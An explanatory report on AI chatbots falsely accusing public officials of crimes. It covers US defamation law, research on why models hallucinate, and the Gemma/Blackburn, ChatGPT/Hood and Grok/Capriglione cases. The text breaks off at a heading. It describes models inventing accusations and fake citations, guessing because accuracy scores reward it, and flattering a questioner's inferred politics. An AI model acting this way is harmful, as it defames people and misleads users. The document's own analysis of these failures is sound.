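# False accusations by AI systems against public officials: causes, prevention, correction and liability

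## What counts as defamation, and how AI systems answer questions about people

AI chatbots and AI search summaries answer questions about named people, and some of those answers accuse a public official (a person who holds elected office or significant government responsibility) of a crime they did not commit. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Ilse Garrow, the invented mayor of the invented town of Pellbrook, took bribes. The chatbot wrongly answers yes and adds that people in Pellbrook say a building contractor paid her. Its only basis is an anonymous post on a local forum, and the post is wrong.

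Whether Garrow could sue depends on defamation law, which covers false statements of fact about an identifiable person that are communicated to a third party and harm the person's reputation. Judges developed this law for newspapers, pamphlets and gossip, and now apply it to AI.

### The elements of defamation

*Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists what a plaintiff in the United States must establish against an AI company. These are the usual elements of defamation: publication to a third party, a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, fault, and harm to reputation. To meet the second element, a statement must assert a fact, be false, and be about the plaintiff, and a claim can fail on any one of these requirements.

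To be defamatory, a statement must assert a fact. "Garrow took bribes" qualifies because bank records or a witness could settle whether it is true, while no record could show "Garrow is the worst mayor in the state" to be false. The line is not always so clear, and speakers often try to cross it by adding softening words. An Ohio sports columnist made the unproven accusation that a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath, and the newspaper defended the column as opinion. Ohio's highest court had accepted that defence in a companion case, partly because the column ran on a sports page under the columnist's photograph and the caption "TD Says". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), holding that opinion has no separate exemption from defamation law, because "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" implies the same facts as "Jones is a liar". The test is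 whether the statement could be proved false in court and whether a reasonable reader would take it as stating actual facts about the person. On that reasoning, an AI system gains very little protection by beginning an answer with "it seems that" if the next words are "Garrow took bribes".

Insults usually fall outside the law for the same reason. In an earlier case that the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Milkovich*, a newspaper had accurately reported that some people called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail". Even a careless reader would have understood the word as a vigorous epithet, not an accusation of a crime. Fabricated images raise a separate problem, because someone first has to work out what claim a picture conveys. Quinn Emanuel describe a January 2026 class action against the AI company xAI in which the plaintiff argues that sexualised images made by its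 chatbot Grok gave the false impression of being real photographs. The accusation against Garrow, by contrast, is a written claim about her conduct that can be checked.

A defamatory statement must be false. Under Alabama law in the early 1960s, the defendant had to persuade the jury that the stated facts were true in all their particulars. In 1986 the Supreme Court shifted the burden to plaintiffs who sue media defendants over speech of public concern. It accepted that some false statements would escape liability because nobody could prove them false. An official falsely accused of a secret payment faces this problem, because it is hard to document that a payment never happened. In most of the AI cases so far, according to Quinn Emanuel, the parties have not disputed falsity.

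Identification is easy when the answer gives Garrow's name and office, but it would be harder if the answer accused "officials at Pellbrook town hall". The U.S. Supreme Court decided *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) partly on this point. The advertisement in that case gave neither the name nor the position of the official who sued. Six witnesses testified that they connected it with him, but the Court found their evidence insufficient. An answer can also attach a true record to the wrong person. One summary from Microsoft's Bing combined an aerospace educator's biography with the criminal record of a man with almost the same name, falsely presenting the educator as a convicted criminal.

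In defamation law, "publication" means that a statement reaches at least one person other than its subject. A private chat with a single user can therefore be enough, provided that a court treats the company, and not the user who typed the prompt, as the speaker. If Garrow typed the question herself and nobody else saw the answer, there would be no publication.

Harm to reputation depends partly on who read the statement and whether they believed it. A false statement read by one sceptical person does a mayor little damage, but one in a summary shown above search results to every voter who looks her up could do a great deal. Courts sometimes presume harm without evidence of loss. In the United States, however, plaintiffs suing over a matter of public concern generally cannot recover presumed damages unless they meet the demanding fault standard that applies to officials who sue.

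### Why officials must prove more

That standard comes from a dispute over a newspaper advertisement. On 29 March 1960 the *New York Times* ran a full-page appeal from supporters of Martin Luther King Jr., which described police action against civil rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. Its errors included saying that police had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times, and that they had "ringed" a college campus, when they had only deployed near it. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the city's police, sued for libel. The jury awarded him $500,000, although he did not try to prove a financial loss and only about 394 of some 650,000 copies had circulated in Alabama.

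The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment and announced a new constitutional rule. A public official cannot recover damages for a defamatory falsehood about official conduct without proving "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the standard has nothing to do with ill will, so a speaker who detests the mayor but honestly believes the charge does not meet it. Negligence is not enough either. Nobody at the *Times* had checked the advertisement against the paper's own news stories, and the Court regarded that as negligence at most.

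The Court was more concerned with protecting true speech than false speech. If critics must guarantee every factual claim or face unlimited damages, they will also withhold accurate criticism because they doubt they can prove it in court or cannot afford to try. The Court called this self-censorship and reasoned that some false statements must go unpunished to give true ones the "breathing space" they need. It noted that Sullivan's award was a thousand times the largest fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute, and that civil defendants lack the protections of a criminal trial. It also thought it fair to give citizens who criticise officials protection comparable to what officials have when citizens sue them over what they say on duty. Later decisions gave two more reasons for treating officials differently from private people. Officials can usually reach an audience to answer a false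 charge, and they chose a public role. Private plaintiffs need to show only a lesser degree of fault, usually negligence.

Four years later, in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much doubt makes a speaker reckless. A candidate for office had read out on television a union member's false charge of criminal conduct against a deputy sheriff, who counts as a public official because the post carries substantial responsibility for governmental affairs. The candidate had no personal knowledge of the matter and had not asked the people in the union office who might have known. The Court still found no recklessness. It asked whether the speaker "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth, not what a prudent person would have done before speaking. The majority conceded that this test might seem to reward ignorance and accepted that fewer plaintiffs would win.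 Justice Fortas dissented, arguing that the candidate had a duty to check and that an official whom someone heedlessly and falsely accuses of crime should have a remedy.

The majority did set limits that bear on Garrow. A speaker's claim of good faith is unlikely to persuade anyone if the speaker made the story up, if it rests wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call, or if there were obvious reasons to doubt the informant. An anonymous forum post looks much like the anonymous call. But the test concerns a person's state of mind, and in *Sullivan* the Court looked for it in the people responsible for the publication. No employee of the AI company read the answer about Garrow before the user did. Courts have only begun to work out the legal consequences of that.

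The rule looks secure for now. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case in which it could have revisited the rule, and only Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissented, as Melissa Quinn of CBS News reported in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN* (2026).

Many other countries have no such rule, but several have adopted narrower defences that address the same concern. *Defamation and Responsible Communication* (Mullender, 2010) traces newer defences in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa to *Sullivan*. Canada's version dates from *Grant v. Torstar* (2009). According to the Canadian legal publication Lexpert, it protects a publisher who cannot prove that a statement on a matter of public interest was true but can show diligence in trying to verify it. In the United States, Garrow would have to prove that the speaker doubted the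 story, and a failure to investigate would not be enough by itself, whereas in Canada the speaker would have to prove that it had tried to verify the story.

### Why "people say that" is usually no defence

The chatbot attributed the false charge that Garrow took money to people in Pellbrook, and some of them may well repeat it. Such attribution rarely protects the speaker, because under the republication rule a person who repeats a defamatory statement can be liable as if he or she had made it first. *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sums up the principle with an old saying, that tale bearers are as bad as tale makers. It adds that in principle it makes no difference if the speaker names the source, reports a denial or mentions that the source has a motive to lie. In one Rhode Island case, a newspaper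 printed an unproven rumour of arson about a local developer along with reasons to disbelieve it, and the court held that the report could still be defamatory.

English law applies the same rule. In *Cookson v Harewood* (1932), Lord Justice Greer said that a defendant does not establish truth by showing that a rumour existed: "you have to prove that the subject matter of the rumour is true". New Zealand applies the rule even to allegations that come from the police or a news site, according to the legal guide Defamation Update. The rule also applies to users of AI systems. In a hypothetical from the law firm Haynes Boone, a reporter asks a chatbot about a college football player, receives a false account that actually concerns another player with the same name, and prints it without checking. The player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform.

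Someone who republishes a defamatory rumour cannot defend themselves by showing that people really do say it. But an American official who sues over the repetition must still prove fault, meaning that the repeater knew the rumour was false or seriously doubted it. In the United States, a statute known as Section 230 also shields online services and their users from liability for content that others supply. Courts have applied it to people who forwarded defamatory emails written by others. Whether it covers text that an AI system composes is unsettled.

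The law allows some repetition of accusations because the public needs to know that they exist. The strongest exception is the fair-report privilege, which protects a substantially accurate and even-handed account of an official proceeding, such as a trial, a government report or a public meeting, but not of a forum post. In many states the privilege applies even when the reporter knows that a witness is probably lying. If a prosecutor had charged Garrow in open court, an AI system could report the charge as a charge without anyone having to establish whether it was true.

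Legal protection for repeating accusations is much less certain when they were made outside official proceedings. In 1977 a federal appeals court recognised a "neutral reportage" privilege for accurate, disinterested reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. Some courts have extended it to other speakers. Buell (2000), in *Start Spreading the News*, argued that even this was outdated because unsubstantiated charges from disreputable sources had become part of the news, and that the constitution should protect their republication too. But most courts that have considered the privilege have rejected it, according to the Volokh Conspiracy. Among them is Pennsylvania's highest court, which in 2004 let two local officials proceed against a newspaper that had accurately reported a councilman's false accusations and printed a denial. There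 is still a real argument for the privilege, because false charges can reveal something about the politician who makes them, and it is uncomfortable in a democracy if insiders know which rumours are circulating and voters do not. Canada's responsible-communication defence partly addresses this concern by also covering mere reportage.

American law also protects some private warnings. A person may pass a rumour to a friend or relative if they say it is a rumour and if their relationship and the interests at stake make that reasonable. This exception seems unlikely to cover a commercial service that answers anyone who asks.

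### Answers from training and answers from fetched pages

An AI system can arrive at the sentence about Garrow by two quite different routes.

An AI system can answer a question about a person by composing text from patterns its language model learned in training. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that the model predicts each next word from the question and the answer so far, without looking anything up or, generally, copying from a particular text. This tends to work for people who appear often in the training text. For example, ChatGPT could accurately describe Richard Nixon's misconduct. For people who appear rarely, the prediction is closer to a best guess from loose associations. An earlier version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The paper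 suggests this happened because he has written academic articles about trade secrets. Small-town mayors, like Lemley, probably appear in the training text far less often than Nixon, so answers about them are more likely to be guesses of this kind.

The other route is retrieval, in which software turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents, usually web pages, and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer, often with links to the pages. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, shows sources this way. Retrieval gives the model current material, but the model still writes the answer by prediction, and the answer can differ from what the pages say. A Minnesota solar company sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to the complaint,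 the sources cited beside the statement did not support it.

How the system produced its answer matters for Garrow. If it fetched the forum post, its answer repeats a rumour. The ordinary republication rule applies, and she can find the post, show that it is anonymous and ask for a correction at the source. If the system fetched nothing, there may be no earlier speaker to find, because the model may have made up the contractor, the payment and the townspeople who talked about them. A reader cannot always tell which has happened. Links usually indicate that the system retrieved a source, but Henderson and colleagues note that models also invent quotations and attribute them to nonexistent articles in reputable publications.

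## How a model invents an accusation

When an AI system invents a bribery scandal about Ilse Garrow without fetching any web pages, the false story can come from how developers train language models and how people question them.

### From a question to a story

Suppose a user asks, "Has Mayor Ilse Garrow been accused of taking bribes?" The model predicts each word from the text so far, so the opening words of its answer strongly affect the rest. If the answer begins "No, there is no record of", most of the likely continuations are harmless. But if it begins "In 2019, Garrow", the likely continuation is an event, and because the question was about bribes, that event will probably be a bribery allegation, even though nobody ever made one. The model then fits later details to the ones it has already invented, and no step checks them against what actually happened.

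Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all correctly formatted but wrong. When answers vary like this between attempts, the training data probably did not contain a clear answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors come from fitting a model to human text in general, and that any system trained that way would make them. They reject the explanation that a model errs because it writes one word at a time and can start a sentence it has no truthful way to finish, pointing out that people also produce one word at a time.

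### Why facts seen once set a floor on errors

The proof concerns the base model, which is the model after the first and largest stage of training, when it has only learned to imitate text. It assumes that this text contains no errors and shows that the model will still produce some.

The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half of them plausible errors chosen at random, and ask which are valid. Any language model can take this test, because one can count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does badly on the test must also do badly at writing:

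error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

The third term is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text, and the first stage of training pushes it towards zero. The remaining term depends on how well the model does on the test. A model can do well on spelling, which follows patterns, but it cannot do well on birthdays it has never seen, because other mayors' birthdays give no information about Garrow's.

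The proof uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model will face. Suppose someone reads 100 news items about mayors, and 20 of them concern a mayor who appears in no other item. About 20% of the next items will then probably concern mayors the reader has not yet read about. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how much the text has missed, and it sets an approximate minimum for the model's errors.

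Suppose the training text states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern someone whose birthday appears only once. Under the theorem, the minimum error rate is that 20%, minus about 0.5 percentage points because there are only 364 wrong dates and about 1.5 points for sampling error. A perfectly calibrated base model will therefore give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove this minimum, because the model learns to give that answer only about as often as it appears in the text. Country capitals appear so often that their minimum error rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

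An expanded version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It mentions town meeting notes as a likely source of facts that appear only once. Much of what a small-town mayor does is recorded only in such notes.

But the theorem fits accusations less well than birthdays. Whether anyone has accused Garrow is a yes-or-no question with only one wrong answer, which makes the subtracted term so large that the floor disappears. A model can also learn the pattern that most mayors never face a bribery charge, and if it always answered "no" it would seldom be wrong. The theorem is better at explaining why an answer that has begun to describe a scandal gets the contractor, the date and the sum wrong than why it began to describe a scandal.

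Experiments support the basic relationship, at least in very simple models. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%, as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate stayed below that share, which is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration rose too. Deliberately repeating about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucinations.

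Another limit is that the original version of this framework, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), has no standard of truth beyond the training text, according to *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up. The original version treats a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents the model learns from. If those documents included a false rumour about Garrow, a model that repeated it would not be hallucinating by this definition. The mathematics therefore covers only invented falsehoods, though repeated ones can harm an official just as much.

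### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Developers train base models further before releasing them as chatbots, partly to reduce false statements, and this helps. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how the field scores them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of naming the right contractor, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented material.

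The 2026 version adds an experiment. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Their published scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and from about 28% to 9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But it lowered accuracy by seven percentage points for GPT-5 and ten for Gemini, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated in the questions how errors would be scored, and adapted the safeguard to match, all four models did better with it than without it, even on plain accuracy. When the stated penalty was three or nine points per error, all four models without the safeguard scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

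This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but weaker evidence that developers have turned down safeguards for that reason, which the experiment did not examine. The paper also concedes that real users rarely state how much a mistake would matter. For example, a false "yes" about a mayor's criminal record is much worse than "I don't know", but somebody asking about it does not usually say so.

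### Questions that supply the accusation

A false story can start largely from the wording of a question. "Why did Garrow take the contractor's money?" presupposes that she took it, and a direct answer has to accept that false premise. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how often models challenge such premises. They turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions of five increasing strengths: a neutral inquiry, a tentative belief, a confident assumption, a request for an article supporting the claim, and a demand for one with citations. They tested models that write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which one might expect to help them catch a bad premise.

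Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. Depending on the model, the reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims across all five strengths, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. In 57% of the 240 failures reviewed by hand, the reasoning included some doubt, and in most of those a small early error spread through the later steps until the conclusion looked coherent. About 12% of the failures contained invented evidence, almost all of it where the user had asked for an article. Asking a chatbot to "write up the Garrow bribery case, with sources" is therefore riskier than asking whether there was a case, because the request both assumes the false claim and asks for evidence of it.

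Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on the positions of German political parties, first with direct questions and then with loaded questions that took a false position for granted. OpenAI's GPT-4o went along with the false premise in 41% of its answers and rejected it in 38%. Even when it had got a fact right in all six direct attempts, it rejected the false premise every time for only about half of the loaded questions. It also leaned towards agreement when asked directly, scoring 90% when the correct answer was "yes" and 64% when it was "no". The paper compares this to the way people avoid contradicting one another to prevent embarrassment.

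Neither study tested accusations against named people, and developers may have trained models to be more careful with those. But a tendency to say "yes" is worse when the question is whether someone committed a crime.

### Details and links that make it look reported

When a model starts describing a scandal, it usually adds the kinds of details found in news stories, such as a year, an office, an accuser with a job title and perhaps a denial. Models learn these conventions well because thousands of articles repeat them, but the facts about Garrow aren't repeated in this way, so an answer can read like a real news story while every detail is false. Readers tend to take such details as a sign that somebody checked, but the model produces them by the same guessing as the rest of the answer.

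A model can also invent links. A newspaper's web address has a recognisable form, often the outlet's name followed by a date and the words of a headline. A model without a search tool can produce an address in that form whether or not the page exists. Models can invent academic citations in the same way. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible computer science title and a year, but all the titles and years were wrong. One chatbot placed the dissertation at Harvard and another at MIT, but the degree was from Carnegie Mellon.

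The theory of facts seen once does not easily explain invented references, because published work tends to appear in many places, including publishers' pages, CVs and other articles, and models ought to remember it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest instead that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database when exact titles matter. An invented news story about Garrow is a simpler case because there was never a real article for the model to remember.

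### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

In October 2025 all of this happened to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. On 29 October she told a Senate hearing that Google's Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, had produced false and serious allegations about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Google's representative replied that hallucinations were a known problem and that the company was working to reduce them. The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a second case, which concerned her.

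When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Google's model Gemma invented a story in which a state trooper alleged sexual misconduct during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate. Nobody had ever accused her. Blackburn replied that her campaign was in 1998, that the trooper did not exist, and that there had been no such news stories. Gemma's links to supposed articles led to error pages and unrelated news. In her letter, Blackburn asked Google whether the answer came from training data, later adjustment of the model or the way it ran. She also asked what the company did to detect political bias and why its safeguards had failed.

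The false answer contains the elements described above: a real office that she had sought, a specific but wrong year, an accuser with a job title, and citations to articles that did not exist. Google has not published a technical account of that answer, so applying the general explanation to it is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Google first responded on the social network X. A TechCrunch report, reproduced by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), quotes the company as saying that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, its web tool for building AI applications, and that it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool". Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to developers through an API, which lets other software connect to the model. Non-developers had been able to get into AI Studio easily,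 since users only had to attest that they were developers, according to Google's explanation quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*.

Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs, gave a fuller reply on 6 November. According to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025), Bhatia called the errors technical issues common to large language models. He said problems arise when consumers use small open models that Google did not design as factual assistants, and when users "enter a misleading premise".

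The point about small models is reasonable, because a smaller model can generally store fewer facts. The point about the premise does not fit this question well, because the question asked whether there had been an accusation without assuming that there had. It would count as neutral on the scale that Sathyanathan and colleagues used. Putting a name next to a crime may still tilt a model towards "yes", but a careful voter checking a rumour would ask the same kind of question.

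Senator Marsha Blackburn answered on 19 November, and her office published *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) two days later. She objected that the withdrawal did not affect the copies of Gemma already in other companies' products, which Google could not recall. She also rejected what she took to be Google's claim that such errors were unavoidable. Google's flagship model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when given the same question, and she concluded that the harm came from "design and deployment choices".

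Whether hallucination is unavoidable depends on how the word is defined. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarises a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct output and counts any other output as a hallucination, even "I don't know" when the correct output is a date. It then constructs a set of correct answers so that they differ from the model's. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and by that definition they are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, decline everything else and never hallucinate.

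An official cares about the second definition, because a model that declines to answer has not accused anyone. On that point Blackburn had the better argument. Her comparison with Gemini is weaker evidence than she suggested, because Gemini is a different product and one good answer does not show how often it answers well. But even without Gemini's store of facts, Gemma could have avoided the false accusation by saying that it could not confirm one.

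### Political bias or ordinary invention

Blackburn also alleged that Google's systems disproportionately target conservatives, whether intentionally or because of biased training data. Bhatia replied that the errors affect people "across the political spectrum" and suggested testing this by substituting other names in the question. Both claims could be true, because a model could invent accusations about politicians of every party but do so more often for one of them. Examples of false stories about politicians of either party therefore neither prove nor refute Blackburn's claim. Her first letter relied on two cases, and Axios quoted no results from the name-swapping that Bhatia proposed.

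Bhatia's suggestion is still close to the right experiment. A researcher would match many Republican and Democratic officials by office, years in public life, amount of press coverage and any real allegations against them, then ask the same version of Gemma the same questions about each official many times. People who did not know the officials' parties would count the invented accusations. Adding made-up names would show how often the model invents a scandal about someone with no political affiliation. If Google is right that this is ordinary hallucination, the rate should depend on how much the model has learned about a person, and the two parties' rates should be about equal. If Blackburn is right, a gap should remain after the matching. Because Gemma's weights are public, outsiders could run the test without Google's help.

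The closest published evidence gives her charge some support. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed six leading models pairs of statements that were identical except for the politician or party, and asked which was more plausible. Republicans as a party received 580 negative associations and 48 positive ones, while Democrats received 43 negative and 600 positive. Some of the negative statements described crimes.

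The test does not show that the models would volunteer false accusations at different rates. It made them choose between two names, so a slight preference could produce a lopsided total. The Republican leaders included Richard Nixon, whose record is an accurate basis for negative associations. Gemma was not among the six models tested. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI vendor with a commercial interest in such testing. In the German study, Lachenmaier and colleagues found an asymmetry in the other direction, with GPT-4o correcting false premises about the far-right AfD more readily than those about other parties.

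Any such test would also have to control for who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. They chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time when they had no information about the questioner, and 19% of the time when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. An apparent bias against one party could therefore partly result from a model trying to please a questioner it assumes belongs to the other. On present evidence, Gemma's answer about Blackburn can be explained without political bias, but the skew that Kumar and colleagues found is large enough that Google should have run the comparison and published it.

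### Brian Hood and the reversed role

An earlier false accusation concerned a real scandal. In the early 2000s Brian Hood worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. According to iTnews' *Reserve Bank whistleblower alleges ChatGPT defamation*, Hood alerted the authorities that officers of that company and another subsidiary, Securency, were paying bribes to win contracts to print foreign banknotes. After he became mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, members of the public told him that ChatGPT named him as one of the guilty parties, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023).

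Sands (2023) reported in *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* that ChatGPT falsely described Hood, the whistleblower, as having pleaded guilty to bribery and gone to prison. Hood told ABC News, in remarks that the legal magazine LSJ repeated, that when he tried ChatGPT himself, it gave the length of the non-existent prison sentence as 30 months. His lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023. He later dropped the case and told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that cost was a huge factor.

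No published test has established why ChatGPT reversed Hood's role, but a likely explanation starts with the words that appear near a name. News coverage of the scandal put his name close to words such as "bribery", "charged" and "Securency", just as it did the names of the accused. His role set him apart, but an article may express that role in a single verb, and "Hood reported the officers" contains the same words as "the officers reported Hood". A model can learn from a few articles that a name is associated with a scandal while learning very little about what that person did.

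When a model has not retained a person's role in a case, its most likely guess is wrong for a whistleblower. Suppose the coverage of a bribery case names ten people: eight defendants, an investigator and the person who reported the crime. A model that has retained only the link between each name and the case will be right most often if it calls all ten defendants, but it will then falsely accuse the investigator and the whistleblower. A prison term is a natural continuation after the word "convicted", which would explain the 30 months.

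Kalai and colleagues give a small example of this loss of information, using an old type of model that predicts each word from only the two before it. Whether the sentence is "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model's prediction depends only on "out of". It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models can use far more of the preceding text, so this is only an analogy for Hood's case, where the model lacked information it had failed to retain from training.

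The question may also have contributed. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024), the false statement came in answer to questions about Hood's role in the scandal. Such a question is fair, but it assumes he had a role without specifying it, which leaves the model to fill one in. The same risk would apply to Garrow if she had reported a corrupt contractor to the police. Investigators, witnesses, prosecutors and officials who order audits are all mentioned alongside crimes they did not commit, and a mayor who pursues corruption diligently will have her name appear near the word more often.

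## How a model turns rumour and misread sources into an accusation

A model can falsely accuse an official even when it works from web pages it has fetched. It may treat a rumour about Ilse Garrow as evidence, drop the word "alleged" from a report, confuse her with somebody else, or repeat a charge after a court has acquitted her.

### Treating a rumour as evidence

Suppose a search finds only the mistaken forum post about Garrow.

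A page might read, "Heard the mayor takes money from a builder, no idea if it's true," and a model might falsely answer, "Mayor Ilse Garrow has taken money from a building contractor."

Basic retrieval does nothing to prevent this. It ranks documents by how closely they resemble the question and, as *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, treats them as equally valid whatever their origin. A post about a mayor taking money closely resembles a question about a mayor taking bribes. An auditor's report that found nothing wrong may never use the word "bribe", so it can rank lower. Commercial search engines also weigh a site's reputation, but that doesn't help much when a forum post is the only page on the subject. The model itself then has to identify the page as rumour.

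In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured how well models disregard untrustworthy sources. They used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources, ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the *New York Times* down to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site and unattributed conspiratorial text. Because the subjects did not exist, a model could learn about them only from the documents. The researchers labelled each document with the web address of its supposed source and instructed the model to disregard untrustworthy ones.

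In one task, the only document that answered the question was unreliable and came with 15 irrelevant pages, so the model should have said "I don't know". In another, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures. In the third, the model had to write a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, and it failed if the unreliable one influenced the summary. The table shows how often three of the models failed when the unreliable document imitated 4chan. The ranges cover pairings with Britannica, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia.

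| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 4chan-style document answers the question | 99.5% | 37% | 99% |
| A reliable document contradicts it | 10–13% | 3–7% | 1–3% |
| Summary of both documents | 20–31% | 5–11% | 41–54% |

The models usually chose the better of two sources, but they often answered even when they had only a poor one. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, almost always chose the newspaper's figure over 4chan's when given both, but it also nearly always answered when given only 4chan. When a false rumour says that a small-town mayor takes bribes, a model usually has only poor sources, because newspapers don't report that a mayor does not take bribes.

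Every model could identify the better sources when asked separately, so ignorance about sources does not explain the failures. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and should be used only if another source corroborated it. No other source did, but Gemini still wrote in its summary that the agency "may" run a grant programme that existed only in the story. Reddit caused more problems than 4chan, influencing between 57% and 87% of the summaries by the three models in the table. Using Reddit is a less obvious mistake, however, because Ahdritz and Kleiman class it as potentially trustworthy.

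The test has limits as a guide to accusations. Most of its questions were about figures such as an agency's budget, not whether a named person had committed a crime. Any answer to the first task also counted as a failure, presumably even one that warned the reader about the source. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. But GPT-4o's error rate was 29% on pairs of real news articles, where a dubious page looks much like a good one, against 20% on the invented documents. Gemini's was 24% against 9%.

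### Grok and Giovanni Capriglione

In July 2025 Grok linked Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House of Representatives, to rumours of an affair before any news outlet had published the story. Capriglione had announced in June that he would run again, then withdrew on 22 July. Rumours of a sex scandal spread on social media the next day, according to Downey (2025) in the political newsletter *The Blast*. When X users asked Grok what was going on, it replied that a post was "likely referring to" Capriglione and to rumours of an affair. *AI bot scooped story on a politician's affair* (Tomlinson, 2025) quotes the reply, which cited only the thread and "recent Texas politics". The wording suggests that the post had not named him and that Grok supplied the name.

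On 25 July the website Current Revolt published an interview with a woman who said she had the affair with Capriglione. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that he then acknowledged an affair "years ago" without confirming who it was with. He denied the interview's further, unproven allegation that he had paid for abortions. Downey noted that neither he nor the woman had offered evidence.

Grok's answer therefore proved partly true, and Tomlinson presents it as a scoop. But it was unsupported when Grok gave it, because Grok cited only online gossip and recent political news. Suppose ten legislators withdraw suddenly, gossip about an affair follows each withdrawal, and three of them did have affairs. A chatbot that names all ten will be right about three and spread a false story about seven, and all ten answers will look equally well founded. Capriglione's admission places him among the three,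 but the sources Grok cited on 23 July could not show that. A tester who scored the answer against what came out later would mark it correct, which would reward the guessing that accuracy scores already encourage.

Grok could have told users that rumours of a scandal were circulating without guessing whom they concerned. In its defence, the words "likely" and "rumors" in its answer were accurate, and people who ask what a thread is about reasonably want to know. But news outlets tend to require more evidence. Quorum Report's *Chair Capriglione admits extramarital affair but refutes allegation he paid for abortions* (2025) describes the abortion claim as undocumented and quotes the editor as saying that in a decade the outlet had never published damaging personal allegations solely on one person's word. When Grok answered, nobody had yet published even one person's account.

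### Dropping "alleged"

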